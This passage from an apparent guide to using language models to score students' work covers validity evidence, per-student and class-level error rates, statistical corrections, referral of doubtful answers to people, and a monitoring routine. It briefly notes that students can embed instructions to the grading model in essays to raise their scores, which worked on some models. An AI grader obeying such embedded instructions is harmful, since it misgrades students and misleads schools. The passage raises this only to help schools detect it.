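Agreement with human raters is evidence that a label fits the answer, but it is almost no evidence of what the student understands or what help the student needs. Suppose 100 students get a 0 and a hint, and 97 of those labels are right. A teacher then asks all 100 a follow-up question, and 40 of them explain the energy shortage correctly. Those 40 didn't need the hint, but a perfect scorer would have withheld it from only three of them. The school would gain more by rewriting the question to ask for a full explanation than by buying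 a better model.

### What ETS asks for, and what it had for GPT-4

Casabianca and colleagues list the evidence that a testing organisation should collect before it uses a generative model's scores. They start from the American testing profession's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which apply to human scoring too, and add checks for problems specific to these models. (The Standards may soon change, since AERA and NCME, two of the associations behind them, have asked their members for input on a revision.)

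The researchers then tried the list on a 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored essays from the GRE (for graduate-school applicants), Praxis Core (for future teachers) and the TOEFL. The prompt contained the rubric but no scored examples. The last column of the table shows how much of the evidence the researchers had.

| Kind of evidence | For any scoring system | Added for generative models | Available for GPT-4 |
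|---|---|---|---|
| Internal structure | Agreement with human raters; a documented link from rubric to construct | Reasons for choosing the model; a record of the prompt; repeated scoring over time | Agreement figures and the prompt, but no repeated scoring |
| Relations to other measures | Correlations with other parts of the test and with outside tests | None | None |
| Response processes | Expert review of answers at every score level, including odd ones | Expert review of the model's stated reasons; tests of answers that try to manipulate it | Experts found the reasons accurate for 65% of the answers they reviewed |
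| Test content | Expert review of whether the question and rubric cover the construct | None | No expert annotations of scored answers |
| Consequences | Studies of how the scores affect students and teaching | None | None |
| Fairness | Comparison of human and machine scores by group | Reports on the model's training data and known biases | Too few answers to compare groups |

GPT-4's agreement with human ratings (QWK) was 0.76 on the GRE, 0.67 on Praxis and 0.55 on the TOEFL. ETS's older engine, e-rater, agreed more closely with them on all three, at 0.88, 0.84 and 0.60. On the GRE and Praxis, GPT-4 typically scored weak essays a point too high and the very best a point too low.

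GPT-4 did much better on a set of 123 TOEFL essays with two human ratings. Its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the second rating, while the two human ratings had a correlation of only 0.70 with each other. But on a larger set of 339 TOEFL essays, GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was 0.61, so the result on the smaller set may overstate how well it agrees with human raters. Casabianca and colleagues add that even strong agreement doesn't show that the model agreed for appropriate reasons. Their prompt gives some cause for concern, because it told GPT-4 to give a 0 to any answer that would frustrate a high-school English teacher, and that instruction is hard to connect to a rubric.

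The researchers conclude that the evidence is too weak to support using GPT-4's scores on these tests unless they are combined with human or e-rater scores. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably agree with the raters more closely. That would improve one cell of the table, but the empty cells would still lack evidence. Someone would still have to test whether students can raise their scores by writing instructions to the model into their essays, which worked on some of the models the researchers tried and failed on others. The researchers warn that collecting all this evidence may make an off-the-shelf model more expensive than it looks.

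Evidence other than agreement with human judges can also be weaker than it seems. At No More Marking, AI judges pick the same essay of a pair as a human judge 82–83% of the time, compared with about 85% for two humans. As further evidence for the AI judges, Christodoulou and Wheadon report that pupils who do well in one AI-judged session tend to do well in the next, and that average scores rise with age as earlier research would predict, quickly at first and then more slowly. Both findings suggest that the scores are not just noise. However, older children also write more, and a child who writes a lot in one session probably does so in the next, so a program that measured only length might well pass both checks. Comparing essays of equal length would be a harder test.

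### One student

Decisions about individual students require the most accurate labels. In the Khan Academy study, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, matched the experts' labels 92.9% of the time across seven criteria. If it judged one student on all seven with that accuracy, and its errors were independent, the chance that all seven labels were correct would be about 60% (0.929⁷). In a class of 30, about 12 students would have at least one wrong label, and two or three of those would have more than one.

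Those figures change if the errors aren't independent. If no student got more than one wrong label, only about 50% of profiles would be completely correct. If all the errors fell on the same students, 93% of profiles would be completely correct and the other 7% would be wrong on every criterion. Accuracy would be 92.9% in every case, so a school needs to look at errors per student as well as errors per label.

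By approximate counts, about 97% of Claude Opus 4.6's "not met" labels were right, but only 81% of its "met" labels were. Giving help after "not met" is therefore much safer than withdrawing it after "met". A platform could ask a second, similar question before moving a student on. If the student would pass both questions or neither, and the model's errors on the two are independent, two "met" labels would be right about 98% of the time.

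### A class average

A teacher deciding what to reteach needs to know how many students have a problem, not which ones. Random scoring errors matter less for this decision because they partly cancel out across students, but a bias in one direction remains however many students there are. If a model consistently scores grammar one point too low, the average for 50,000 students will also be one point too low.

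Yes/no labels can produce the wrong average even when the model is equally accurate on positive and negative answers. The model in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, flagged 300 of 1,000 answers when only 250 were positive, so the observed rate was 30% and the true rate was 25%. Scoring more students doesn't correct this error, because the observed rate only gets closer to 30%. In a class of 30 with the same true rate, chance errors could easily put the observed rate anywhere from 19% to 41%. With 1,000 students, the range narrows to about 28–32%.

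A standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, undoes the distortion. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models' labels:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.20 ÷ 0.80, which gives 25%.

The correction can be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model labelled 29.4% of 2,977 British police incident logs as showing signs of mental ill health. After the researchers used human reviews to adjust for the model's errors, the estimate fell to 22.9%, with a 95% interval from 19.4% to 26.7%.

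The accuracy of a corrected rate depends on how accurately sensitivity and specificity were estimated. If the school estimated both from 200 human-scored answers, 50 of them positive, the corrected 25% would have a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 31%, which includes the uncorrected figure. For a single class of 30, the interval would extend about 14 points either way, and the teacher would do better to read the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the model is poor. With a sensitivity and a specificity of 60%, the formula divides by 0.20, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate.

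The error rates also have to apply to the answers being scored. Suppose specificity drops to 85% in a new class because more students write nearly correct answers. With the same true rate of 25%, the model would flag about 34% of answers, and a correction based on the old 90% would give an estimate of about 30%. The safest remedy is to score a random sample of the new answers by hand and calculate the error rates from those. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), which deals with online platforms, recommends this over using a convenient set of examples from elsewhere.

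### The physics explanations

A study of a large American physics course shows how much a model's apparent reliability can differ between class level and student level. In *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, Savage and Rebello (2025) turned three multiple-choice questions about energy and momentum into written ones. GPT-4o marked about 1,150 students' answers to each question as correct or incorrect and sorted the incorrect explanations into categories. One person also marked a random fifth of the answers, 231 per question.

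The abstract reports a discrepancy of 0–3% between the model and the human grader, which is the difference in the share of answers each marked correct. On the three questions, the model marked 33%, 27% and 45% of answers correct, and the human marked 34%, 30% and 45%. These shares can match even when the two disagree about many individual students, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

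The paper also gives Cohen's kappa for each question. From that we can estimate how often the two raters disagreed, if we assume that the model marked the same share of answers correct in the sample as in the whole course.

| Question | Marked correct: model | Marked correct: human | Kappa | Estimated disagreements, of 231 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet and blocks | 33% | 34% | 0.74 | 27 (12%) |
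| Colliding spheres | 27% | 30% | 0.65 | 33 (14%) |
| Bouncing balls | 45% | 45% | 0.89 | 13 (5%) |

On the last question, the model and the human scorer had identical totals but disagreed on about 13 students in the sample. Those disagreements matter little to an instructor who only wants to know whether most of the course can explain the idea. Disagreement on one answer in seven or eight, as on the other two questions, would be serious if the scores were used for grades.

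Even the match between totals is less certain than it looks. The model's percentages cover the whole course, but the human's come from only the sample, so the human figures are uncertain by five or six points either way.

The categories are more useful for teaching than the totals, but less evidence supports them. The human check covered only whether an answer was correct. Savage and Rebello ran the model repeatedly and found that the main categories kept appearing, which is evidence of reliability. But one of their published examples raises doubts about what the categories mean. A student wrote that solving the spheres problem takes both the energy principle and the momentum principle. GPT-4o's output mentioned this, but the model still put the answer under "Omission of Energy Conservation" because the student hadn't explained how to apply the principle. The model put 37% of the course in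 a category of that name. An instructor might respond by telling students to remember energy conservation, when some of them needed practice in using it. A physics teacher could check how common such cases are by sorting 100 of the incorrect answers without seeing the model's categories.

### A comparison of groups

Comparing two groups requires the model to have the same error rates in both. Suppose 25% of the students in each group have met a criterion and specificity is 90% in both, but sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in the other, perhaps because the model often misses correct ideas in informal writing. The model will label 30% of the first group and 27.5% of the second as having met the criterion, a difference of 2.5 percentage points even though the groups are equal.

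An analyst is more likely to mistake this false gap for a real difference in attainment when the sample is larger. A gap of 2.5 points is well within chance with 400 students in each group, but would be highly statistically significant with 25,000. The false gap also grows with the share of students who truly meet the criterion, and would be six points if that share were 60% in both groups.

Correcting both groups' figures with the average sensitivity, 85%, gives estimates of 26.7% and 23.3%, which widens the gap to 3.3 points. Both estimates come to 25% when each group's figure is corrected with its own sensitivity. Measuring the difference in sensitivity to within ten points takes nearly 100 actual positives from each group, or about 400 human-scored answers per group at this base rate.

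Labeling errors also distort measured progress over time. If the true rate rises from 25% to 50% and the model's error rates stay at 10%, the observed rate rises from 30% to 50%, so a gain of 25 points looks like 20. Changing models between the two tests could distort the measured gain further.

### Are imperfect labels good enough for small decisions?

Few schools can collect evidence on this scale, and many people argue that they don't need to for everyday teaching. Getting Smart's *A Hint is Not a Diploma* (2026), an opinion piece from an American education site, proposes requiring more evidence for decisions with greater consequences. It puts hints, practice questions and formative feedback in the lowest tier because they are advisory and easy to override, and calls the consequences of an error there "negligible". It puts placement recommendations and dropout warnings in a middle tier,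 and decisions such as graduation and special-education identification in the highest.

There is a good case for letting a model comment on a new question before a school has hand-scored several hundred answers to it. If the scoring had to come first, most new questions would get no automated feedback, and many students would wait days for any response. A hint that is right nine times out of ten may be much better than that. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) also describes low-stakes diagnostic feedback and teacher triage as plausible uses, though it says that a high score on one dataset doesn't establish validity for any use.

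Small errors add up when they repeatedly affect the same student. Suppose a platform moves students to the next topic after three "met" labels in a row. If a student understands everything from the start and the model recognises 93% of their correct answers, they need about 3.5 questions per topic on average. If the model recognises only 60% of another student's equally correct answers because of how that student writes, the average rises to about nine, which over 20 topics means about 180 questions instead of 70. Each decision to ask another question is harmless and reversible, but together they could delay the student by months.

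A single wrong label can also do harm. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) studied an automated grader in a university programming course. The grader, a simple statistical model that was about 87% accurate, marked students' short explanations of what a piece of code does. The researchers gave 65 students practice questions, some of which the system always marked right or always marked wrong, whatever the student wrote. The students then answered a slightly altered version of each question. The table shows the estimated chance of getting the altered version right.

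| Practice answer | Mark it received | Interviews | Online survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 40% | 37% |
| Wrong | Right | 29% | 16% |
| Right | Right | 67% | 67% |
| Right | Wrong | 62% | 36% |

Undeserved credit harmed students in both settings. All students saw model answers after every question, so they could have found their mistakes, but those marked right spent less time on the model answers. In the survey, students who had written a wrong answer recognised this an estimated 75% of the time if the system marked it wrong and 20% of the time if it marked it right. Marking a correct answer wrong did clear harm only in the survey. Li and colleagues suggest that the other students were protected by explaining their thinking to an interviewer, which students doing homework alone can't do. Students took the later test in the same session, so the study can't show how long the harm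 lasts.

Students may also change how they write. In *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*, Hsu, Li and colleagues found that students on a similar course had mistaken theories about how the grader worked, which could lead them to write worse answers.

A decision is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the mistake, and teachers may not. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports an experiment in which teachers reviewed identical student work with a score attributed to either an AI or another teacher. When the score was too harsh, the resulting unfairness was 22% larger if the score was attributed to an AI. Getting Smart warns that scores in its middle tier can silently shape what teachers expect of a student. A long run of "not met" labels on a dashboard could have the same effect, even if each label was only a hint at first.

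The tiers are still a sensible starting point, but a school should choose the tier for each use based on the labels' effect over a term. A hint that nobody stores belongs in the bottom tier. A system that keeps a record of the same labels and uses it to choose a student's work belongs in the middle tier, and the school should regularly check on the students it holds back longest.

### Whether students learn more

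Showing that actions based on a label help students requires evidence about learning, and there is very little. Many studies measure agreement with teachers or ask students what they think. In *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores* (2025), for example, students mostly found a model's feedback on their essays useful and accurate, though it arrived late enough that it probably did little for their later writing.

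Trials that measure students' performance often assess only the revised draft. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 354 students on an economics course. One group got ordinary comments from a teaching assistant. The other got comments from an assistant who had seen a model's suggestions and could use, edit or ignore them, and this group wrote better revisions. The trial is good evidence that combining a model with an assistant improves revisions, but it doesn't show that students would write a better essay next time, since they can improve a draft just by following instructions.

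*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises a trial with 459 tenth-graders learning English, some of whom got feedback from a language model on an argumentative essay. Their revisions were better than those of students who got no feedback, by 0.19 standard deviations. On a new essay about another topic, the difference was 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (p = .259). The p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.36, so the feedback may have taught the students nothing that carried over or a useful amount.

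Results from programming courses are similar. *It's Complicated* (2026), a study of a live course, found that in several comparisons, students who got a model's feedback were more likely to succeed with their next submission. It found no clear link between feedback and whether students eventually solved the exercise. On some measures, students who got feedback progressed faster in one part of the course and slower in another.

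Other findings are more positive. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) cites a study in which students with access to an automated grader wrote mathematical proofs that scored 11% better than other students' proofs. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) cites several studies in which students did at least as well with a model's feedback as with a person's, along with some negative results. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) limits the benefit, in its title, to learners who choose to use the feedback, and those learners may be more motivated to begin with.

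All of these studies evaluate feedback as a package, including the comments, the timing and the chance to revise. None compares a more accurate scorer with a less accurate one, so they can't show how accurate the labels have to be before students benefit. A useful trial would randomly assign classes to feedback based on a model's labels, feedback based on a teacher's labels, or the school's usual practice, then test all students on new questions several weeks later without help.

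### Matching the evidence to the use

| Use | What has to be true | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| A hint or practice question straight after an answer | Most labels are right, and later work exposes the mistakes | Sensitivity and specificity on the school's own answers; a check that students read the feedback even after a "met" label |
| Choosing a student's work over a term | Errors don't keep falling on the same students | Error rates by student, writing style and group; several questions per skill; a regular look at students who stay on a topic unusually long |
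| Deciding what to teach a class again | The overall rate and the categories are right | A random human-scored sample of the same answers; a corrected rate with its interval; a teacher's blind check of the categories |
| Comparing groups or years | Error rates are equal, or the school knows each one | Separate sensitivity and specificity for each group or year, with about 100 true positives in each; the same model version throughout |
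| Claiming that the feedback improves learning | Students do better later, without help | A randomised trial with new questions after a delay |
| A mark that counts towards a grade or qualification | Each student's total is right, for reasons that fit the rubric | Every kind of evidence on the ETS list, including fairness and consequences; human marking alongside the model; a workable appeal |

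## Sending doubtful answers to a person

If people mark every answer alongside the model, the school loses most of the time it hoped to save. A common compromise is *referral*, in which the model labels every answer, the software calculates how doubtful each label is, and a person or a stronger model scores the answers whose labels pass a threshold of doubt. The idea is older than language models. According to Burleigh, ETS's e-rater withholds scores from answers that it flags as unscorable, and the Intelligent Essay Assessor sends essays to human raters when its confidence is low.

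### Errors left and work saved

Referring more answers costs more time and usually leaves fewer errors. The remaining errors come from two places:

errors left = model's errors on answers not referred + reviewer's errors on referred answers

Suppose a model labels 1,000 answers and gets 100 wrong. The table shows how many errors would remain after sending different shares of the answers to a person. AUC here measures how well the doubt signal separates the model's wrong labels from its right ones. The calculation assumes that the signal has a bell-shaped distribution for each group, with equal spread.

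| Share referred | Random choice, perfect reviewer | AUC 0.65, perfect reviewer | AUC 0.85, perfect reviewer | AUC 0.85, reviewer wrong on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 95 | 88 | 70 | 75 |
| 10% | 90 | 79 | 54 | 64 |
| 20% | 80 | 64 | 34 | 54 |
| 40% | 60 | 41 | 14 | 54 |

With the weaker signal, checking 200 answers removes 36 errors, 16 more than checking 200 at random. With the stronger signal, it removes 66. In the last column, checking 40% of answers instead of 20% doubles the reviewer's work without reducing the number of errors, because the extra 200 answers contain about 20 of the model's errors and the reviewer makes about 20 new ones. A reviewer can get 10% of doubtful answers wrong without being unusually careless, since these answers are often hard for people to score too.

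### Signals of doubt

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, because it arrives in the same reply as the score, but the values tend to be high. In the tests by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, 86% of the stated confidences and token probabilities were above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 would have sent very few answers to a person. A school has to base its threshold on the values its own model produces.

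The same study measured how many answers a school could leave to the model while keeping the error rate on those answers to 10%. If the school chose them by the model's stated confidence, it could leave the four larger models an average of 31% of the answers in one set of short science answers, 17% in the other and 4% in university chemistry. If it used five repeated votes instead, it could leave them less than 1% in all three. These open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 got 22–27% of all labels wrong, so 10% was a demanding target. Even so, a school using the best signal would have had to check more than two-thirds of the answers by hand.

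*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) defines four simple measures of disagreement between repeated runs, and they can rank answers differently. Suppose two answers each get a 2 in six of ten runs. In the other four runs, the first answer always gets a 1, while the second gets two 1s, a 0 and a 3, so its scores are more spread out.

| Measure | First answer | Second answer | More doubtful |
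|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different scores | 2 | 4 | Second |
| Share of runs that differ from the most common score | 40% | 40% | Equal |
| Entropy (how widely the runs are spread) | 0.67 | 1.09 | Second |
| Lead of the most common score over the next | 2 runs | 4 runs | First |

None of the four measures gives more weight to a split between 0 and 3 than to one between 1 and 2, so a school that awards marks may also want to consider the size of the gap between scores. The choice of measure makes no difference when all the runs agree, as they usually did in the tests by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues.

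Disagreement between different models can reveal errors that one model repeats on every run, but how well this works depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* found it effective for structured physics questions with one right answer. For essays, disagreement was worse at finding errors than choosing answers at random. The models gave most essays middling marks, so differences between their marks didn't show which essays they had marked wrongly.

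A mid-range score from the model is another possible sign that a person should check an answer, because models make more errors on partly correct answers to checklist questions. A school could refer every answer that the model marks as meeting four to seven of ten criteria, without paying for extra requests. But the model's total may itself be wrong, and if it gives full marks to an answer that deserves six, nobody will check that answer. The rule is also less useful for essays, because if a model bunches its marks in the middle, the school would have to refer much of the batch.

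Ordinary software can flag some answers before they reach the model, such as blank ones, answers in the wrong language, unusually long ones and those containing instructions to the model. A blank answer can safely get a 0, and a person should look at the other flagged answers. Spotting off-topic or unusual answers takes more work. One way is to compare each answer's embedding with those of answers that people have already scored, and refer the answer to a person if none of them is similar. Cong and colleagues also use embeddings, but to find answers whose closest neighbours got conflicting human labels.

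### Khan Academy's cascade

A *cascade* refers doubtful answers to a larger model instead of a person. Burleigh tested three cascades on the 2,100 yes/no decisions from Khan Academy's maths conversations. Each small model had to give a short reason and a verdict, then answer the question "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?" The large model from the same company had also scored every decision, so Burleigh could simulate any confidence threshold for referring a decision.

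No person reviewed the referred decisions, so the results show how closely a cheap system can match an expensive one, not what human review would add.

For each pair, Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. No threshold achieved this for the Gemini pair, so he used the one with the highest kappa. The fourth column below is estimated from the published kappas.

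| Small model, large model | AUC of small model's confidence | Referred | Small model's errors among those referred | Kappa: small alone | Cascade | Large alone | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 7% | about 50 of 174 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 47% | about 200 of 248 | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 0.678 | 13% | about 100 of 221 | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

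The Claude cascade was the most accurate of the cascades, but referral contributed little to that because Haiku alone was already close to Opus. Opus got about 35 of the 139 referred decisions wrong, so referral reduced the total from about 174 errors to about 160, compared with 149 for Opus alone. The 95% interval for the cascade's shortfall from Opus runs up to 0.039, slightly more than the 0.036 gap between Haiku and Opus, so the results are consistent with referral making no difference.

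If a reviewer had judged the same 139 decisions perfectly, about 125 errors would have remained, fewer than Opus made on its own. For a school with a little staff time, careful human review of 7% of decisions might therefore be more useful than a larger model.

GPT-5.4-nano's stated confidence, by contrast, was too low, so it referred almost half of the decisions. That caught most of its errors but made the cascade cost about $3.54 per thousand decisions. Haiku alone cost $1.64 and had a higher kappa. Before building a cascade, a school should check whether another small model would do better alone.

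All three small models' confidence ratings were lower on average when the human experts disagreed. Haiku's average fell from 0.91 on unanimous decisions to 0.83 on split ones, GPT-5.4-nano's from 0.82 to 0.77, and Gemini's from 0.99 to 0.98. Confidence also tended to be lower on decisions that took the experts longer. Burleigh points out that both patterns could have a simple cause, such as long conversations being harder for both the models and the experts, but they suggest the ratings aren't arbitrary.

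Answers that experts disagree on are also difficult for human review to settle. When three experts split two to one, an expert picked at random from the three will match the majority only two times out of three. Sending such an answer to one teacher therefore replaces the model's doubtful score with another. If the mark is important, at least two people should score the referred answers independently.

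### SURE: human review of doubtful scores

Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation (SURE) sends doubtful scores to people, but so far only in simulation. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (2026) tested it on 46 psychology students' answers to 130 open questions and coding exercises in a programming course. Each answer could earn 0 to 1 point in steps of 0.25.

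Three small OpenAI models from 2025 (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b) scored every answer 20 times. The most common score became the prediction, and the share of runs that gave it became the certainty. The researchers also combined the three models into an ensemble. They used the first assignment to choose a certainty threshold of 0.7, then tested it on the other four. For each answer below the threshold, they replaced the predicted score with one drawn at random from the scores given by up to four human graders.

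On the test assignments, the ensemble with SURE gave the right score an estimated 93% of the time, within the human graders' range of 91% to 95%. The single models reached 78% to 89%, because many of their wrong scores had a certainty above 0.7. Review also prevented some very large errors. Without review, the ensemble gave one student a grade 3.2 points outside the human graders' range on the Dutch ten-point scale, while the largest gap after review was 0.4 points.

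The ensemble was the only setup that matched the human graders on all four test assignments. It typically reduced grading time by 26–58%, compared with the 40–90% reported in the paper's abstract. The single models often saved more time, partly because they failed to flag their errors for a person to check.

The researchers later repeated the test with GPT-5 alone and with a new ensemble of GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Codestral, a model designed to write code. Each model scored every answer seven times. The table compares the resulting course grades with the range of grades from the human graders.

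| Method | Students with a grade in the human range, of 46 | Largest gap from that range (points) | Grading time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one run | 34 | 0.5 | 100% |
| GPT-5, vote | 36 | 0.6 | 100% |
| GPT-5 with SURE | 40 | 0.5 | about 93% |
| New ensemble, vote | 11 | 0.9 | 100% |
| New ensemble with SURE | 44 | 0.3 | about 40% |

One grader originally spent 748 minutes on these assignments. GPT-5 with SURE left that grader 52 minutes of work, and the ensemble left 432. The ensemble took about six more hours of the grader's time and brought four more students' grades into the human range, but GPT-5's grades were never more than half a point outside that range. Whether the ensemble is worth the extra time depends on how many of those students were close to the pass mark.

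A threshold that suits one model may not suit another, as the 0.7 threshold in this study showed. For a school without enough human-scored answers to choose a threshold, the paper suggests referring either a fixed share of the answers, starting with the most doubtful, or any answer on which even one run differs from the others.

If many of the referred answers come from one question, rewriting its rubric may save more work than reviewing them. In the same course, an old rubric deducted a point unless the student explicitly mentioned "division by zero", and GPT-4o penalised students who wrote that you cannot divide by 0. It scored 45% of the answers to that question wrongly. After the researchers reworded the rubric, newer models scored 14% wrongly on average, though some of the improvement may have come from the change of models.

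### What a simulated reviewer leaves out

The simplest simulations replace every referred label with the reference label, which assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. In the first table, that assumption leaves 20 errors uncounted when the school refers 20% of the answers. SURE's simulation is more realistic because it uses scores from real graders, including their mistakes, but it still favours human review in several ways.

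The researchers treated the graders' most common score as correct and, in a tie, accepted every tied score. If three graders gave an answer three different scores, all three counted as correct, so the simulated reviewer could not be wrong on the answers that graders disagreed about most. Replacing the model's scores with those of the same graders also tends to bring a student's grade into the range of the human graders' grades.

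The graders also worked under better conditions than a real reviewer would. They scored all the answers to one question before going on to the next, and they didn't see the model's scores. A reviewer of referred answers gets hard cases from different questions, with few ordinary answers for comparison. The time estimates include the time graders spent on the referred answers but not the time a reviewer would lose switching between questions. The researchers acknowledge that drawing a grader at random for each answer also averages out strict and lenient graders. In practice, one strict teacher may review all of a student's referred answers.

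### Errors made with full confidence

Referral can't catch wrong labels that come with high confidence. About 125 of Haiku's 174 errors in the Khan Academy test were above the confidence threshold, so they would have stayed in the results even if a reviewer had corrected every error referred to them. Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026), in *Smarter Together*, cite earlier work in which 22% of a model's wrong scores came with high confidence. Their own system, built partly by staff of the education company Geniebook, tags each score as "high" or "low" confidence. In a study with 14 teachers, the tags influenced whether they left the grading to the system. A wrong score tagged "high" is therefore especially likely to go unchecked.

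Using several models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the most extreme cases in the physics study, all five models gave zero to a completely correct answer because it differed from a false solution in the prompt. Since the models agreed, a rule that refers answers only when models disagree would not have sent these answers to a person.

To estimate how many errors its referrals miss, a school can also send people a random sample of the answers it wouldn't otherwise refer. Suppose it refers 200 of 1,000 answers and 34 errors remain among the other 800. A random sample of 100 of those 800 would contain about four errors. Checking the sample would therefore correct few errors, and the estimated error rate of 4% would be rough, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 10%.

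Checking a random sample of the unreferred answers is mainly useful for finding repeated mistakes. If all four errors in the sample involve students who wrote "tired" and got credit for mentioning energy production, the school can search the other 700 answers for that word and rescore them. A sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including a mistake that affects 5% of the unreferred answers, but only a 63% chance of including one that affects 1%.

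The reviewers shouldn't know which answers come from the sample, because they may assume the model scored those correctly and read them less carefully. The school should also compare how often it refers answers from different groups of students. If the model's confidence ratings are lower for informal writing, students who write that way will wait longer for their results. If the ratings are high even when the model scores informal writing wrongly, reviewers will see too few of those students' answers.

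### Do teachers drift towards the model's score?

A reviewer who sees the model's score first may simply accept it. The best available evidence on whether teachers do this is the experiment with inaccurate scores mentioned in the previous section. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. A list beside the score marked each of the exercise's five parts as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair score, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the other half read that an AI system had.

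| Fair score | Average distance of teachers' scores from it: "colleague" | "AI" | Difference after statistical adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the 5 was too harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 2 (the 5 was too generous) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The reported 22% increase for harsh scores comes from the adjusted difference of 0.30 points. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Either way, calling the score AI-generated had a small effect compared with the teachers' overall distance from the fair score. That distance was 1.4 to 1.9 points, even though the teachers had been told which parts were correct.

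The 5 may have pulled the teachers' scores towards it, whoever had supposedly given it, but the experiment can't establish this because no teachers graded the exercise without seeing a score. AEA RCT Registry's *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* describes a planned experiment that could establish this, in which about 1,500 teachers would see no AI score, an AI score, or an AI score with an explanation.

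Evidence on having people grade before they see a model's grade comes from recruitment. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) studied evaluators who used a 1-to-5 scale to grade essays by applicants for teaching posts in Ghana. For some applications, the evaluators entered a grade, then saw GPT-4's grade and could revise their own. When the two grades differed, the evaluators revised theirs 28.5% of the time, and 80.6% of the final grades still differed from the model's.

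Like the Greek teachers, the evaluators seemed more willing to accept a machine's grade when it was harsher than their own. They revised 62% of their grades when GPT-4's was lower but only 23% when it was higher. But GPT-4 was usually more generous than they were, so its rare lower grades may have drawn their attention to real faults.

These results suggest that people tend to keep a judgment once they have written it down. They don't prove that scoring first reduces drift, because none of the evaluators saw the model's grade before entering their own. Keeping their own judgment wasn't always wise either, since GPT-4's grades predicted the applicants' later interview scores better than the evaluators' first grades did.

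Following a model can help when the model is usually right. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking each required. The model was 95% accurate, and its suggestions made the teachers more accurate. With referral, however, the reviewer mostly sees answers on which the model is unreliable. Haiku got about 6% of the decisions above its threshold wrong but over a third of those below it. A reviewer who follows the model on decisions below the threshold will keep many of the errors that referral was supposed to correct.

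I would therefore hide the model's score until the reviewer has entered one, even without a direct test of this. Hiding the score takes almost no extra work, and an independent score is more informative than one the model may have influenced. If the two scores differ by more than an agreed amount, a second person can decide.

Hiding the model's score doesn't guarantee careful reading. The Ghanaian evaluators knew in advance which applications would come with the model's grade, and they spent about 10% less time on those before entering their own. Warnings may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, an experiment on a classification task, 93% of people who had been warned that the AI could make mistakes later reported noticing some, compared with 82% of those who hadn't been. But people who notice errors don't necessarily correct them. A school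 can measure how well its reviewers correct errors by including some answers with known scores among the referred ones.

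## Running a scoring system: monitoring, appeals and the law

Referral catches doubtful answers one at a time, but it won't reveal that a school's model has become less accurate since September, or that a software fault has given a few good essays a zero. Schools need regular checks to find such problems, and students need a way to challenge the errors that the checks miss.

### A routine for the school year

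A school can follow this routine without specialist staff, as long as somebody is responsible for each step:

1. *Fix the model version.* Request a specific dated version, and write down its settings and the exact prompt.
2. *Run a fixed set of answers every week.* Use a few hundred answers that people have already scored, and count the labels that have changed.
3. *Rescore a random sample of new answers by hand.* Include answers the model was confident about, and hide its labels from the people doing the scoring.
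4. *Break the errors down* by question and by group of students.
5. *Retest after any change* to the model, the prompt, the rubric or the surrounding software.
6. *Keep records.* For each answer, store the model version, prompt, reply, label and any correction by a person.
7. *Tell students* that a model scored their work and how to challenge the score.

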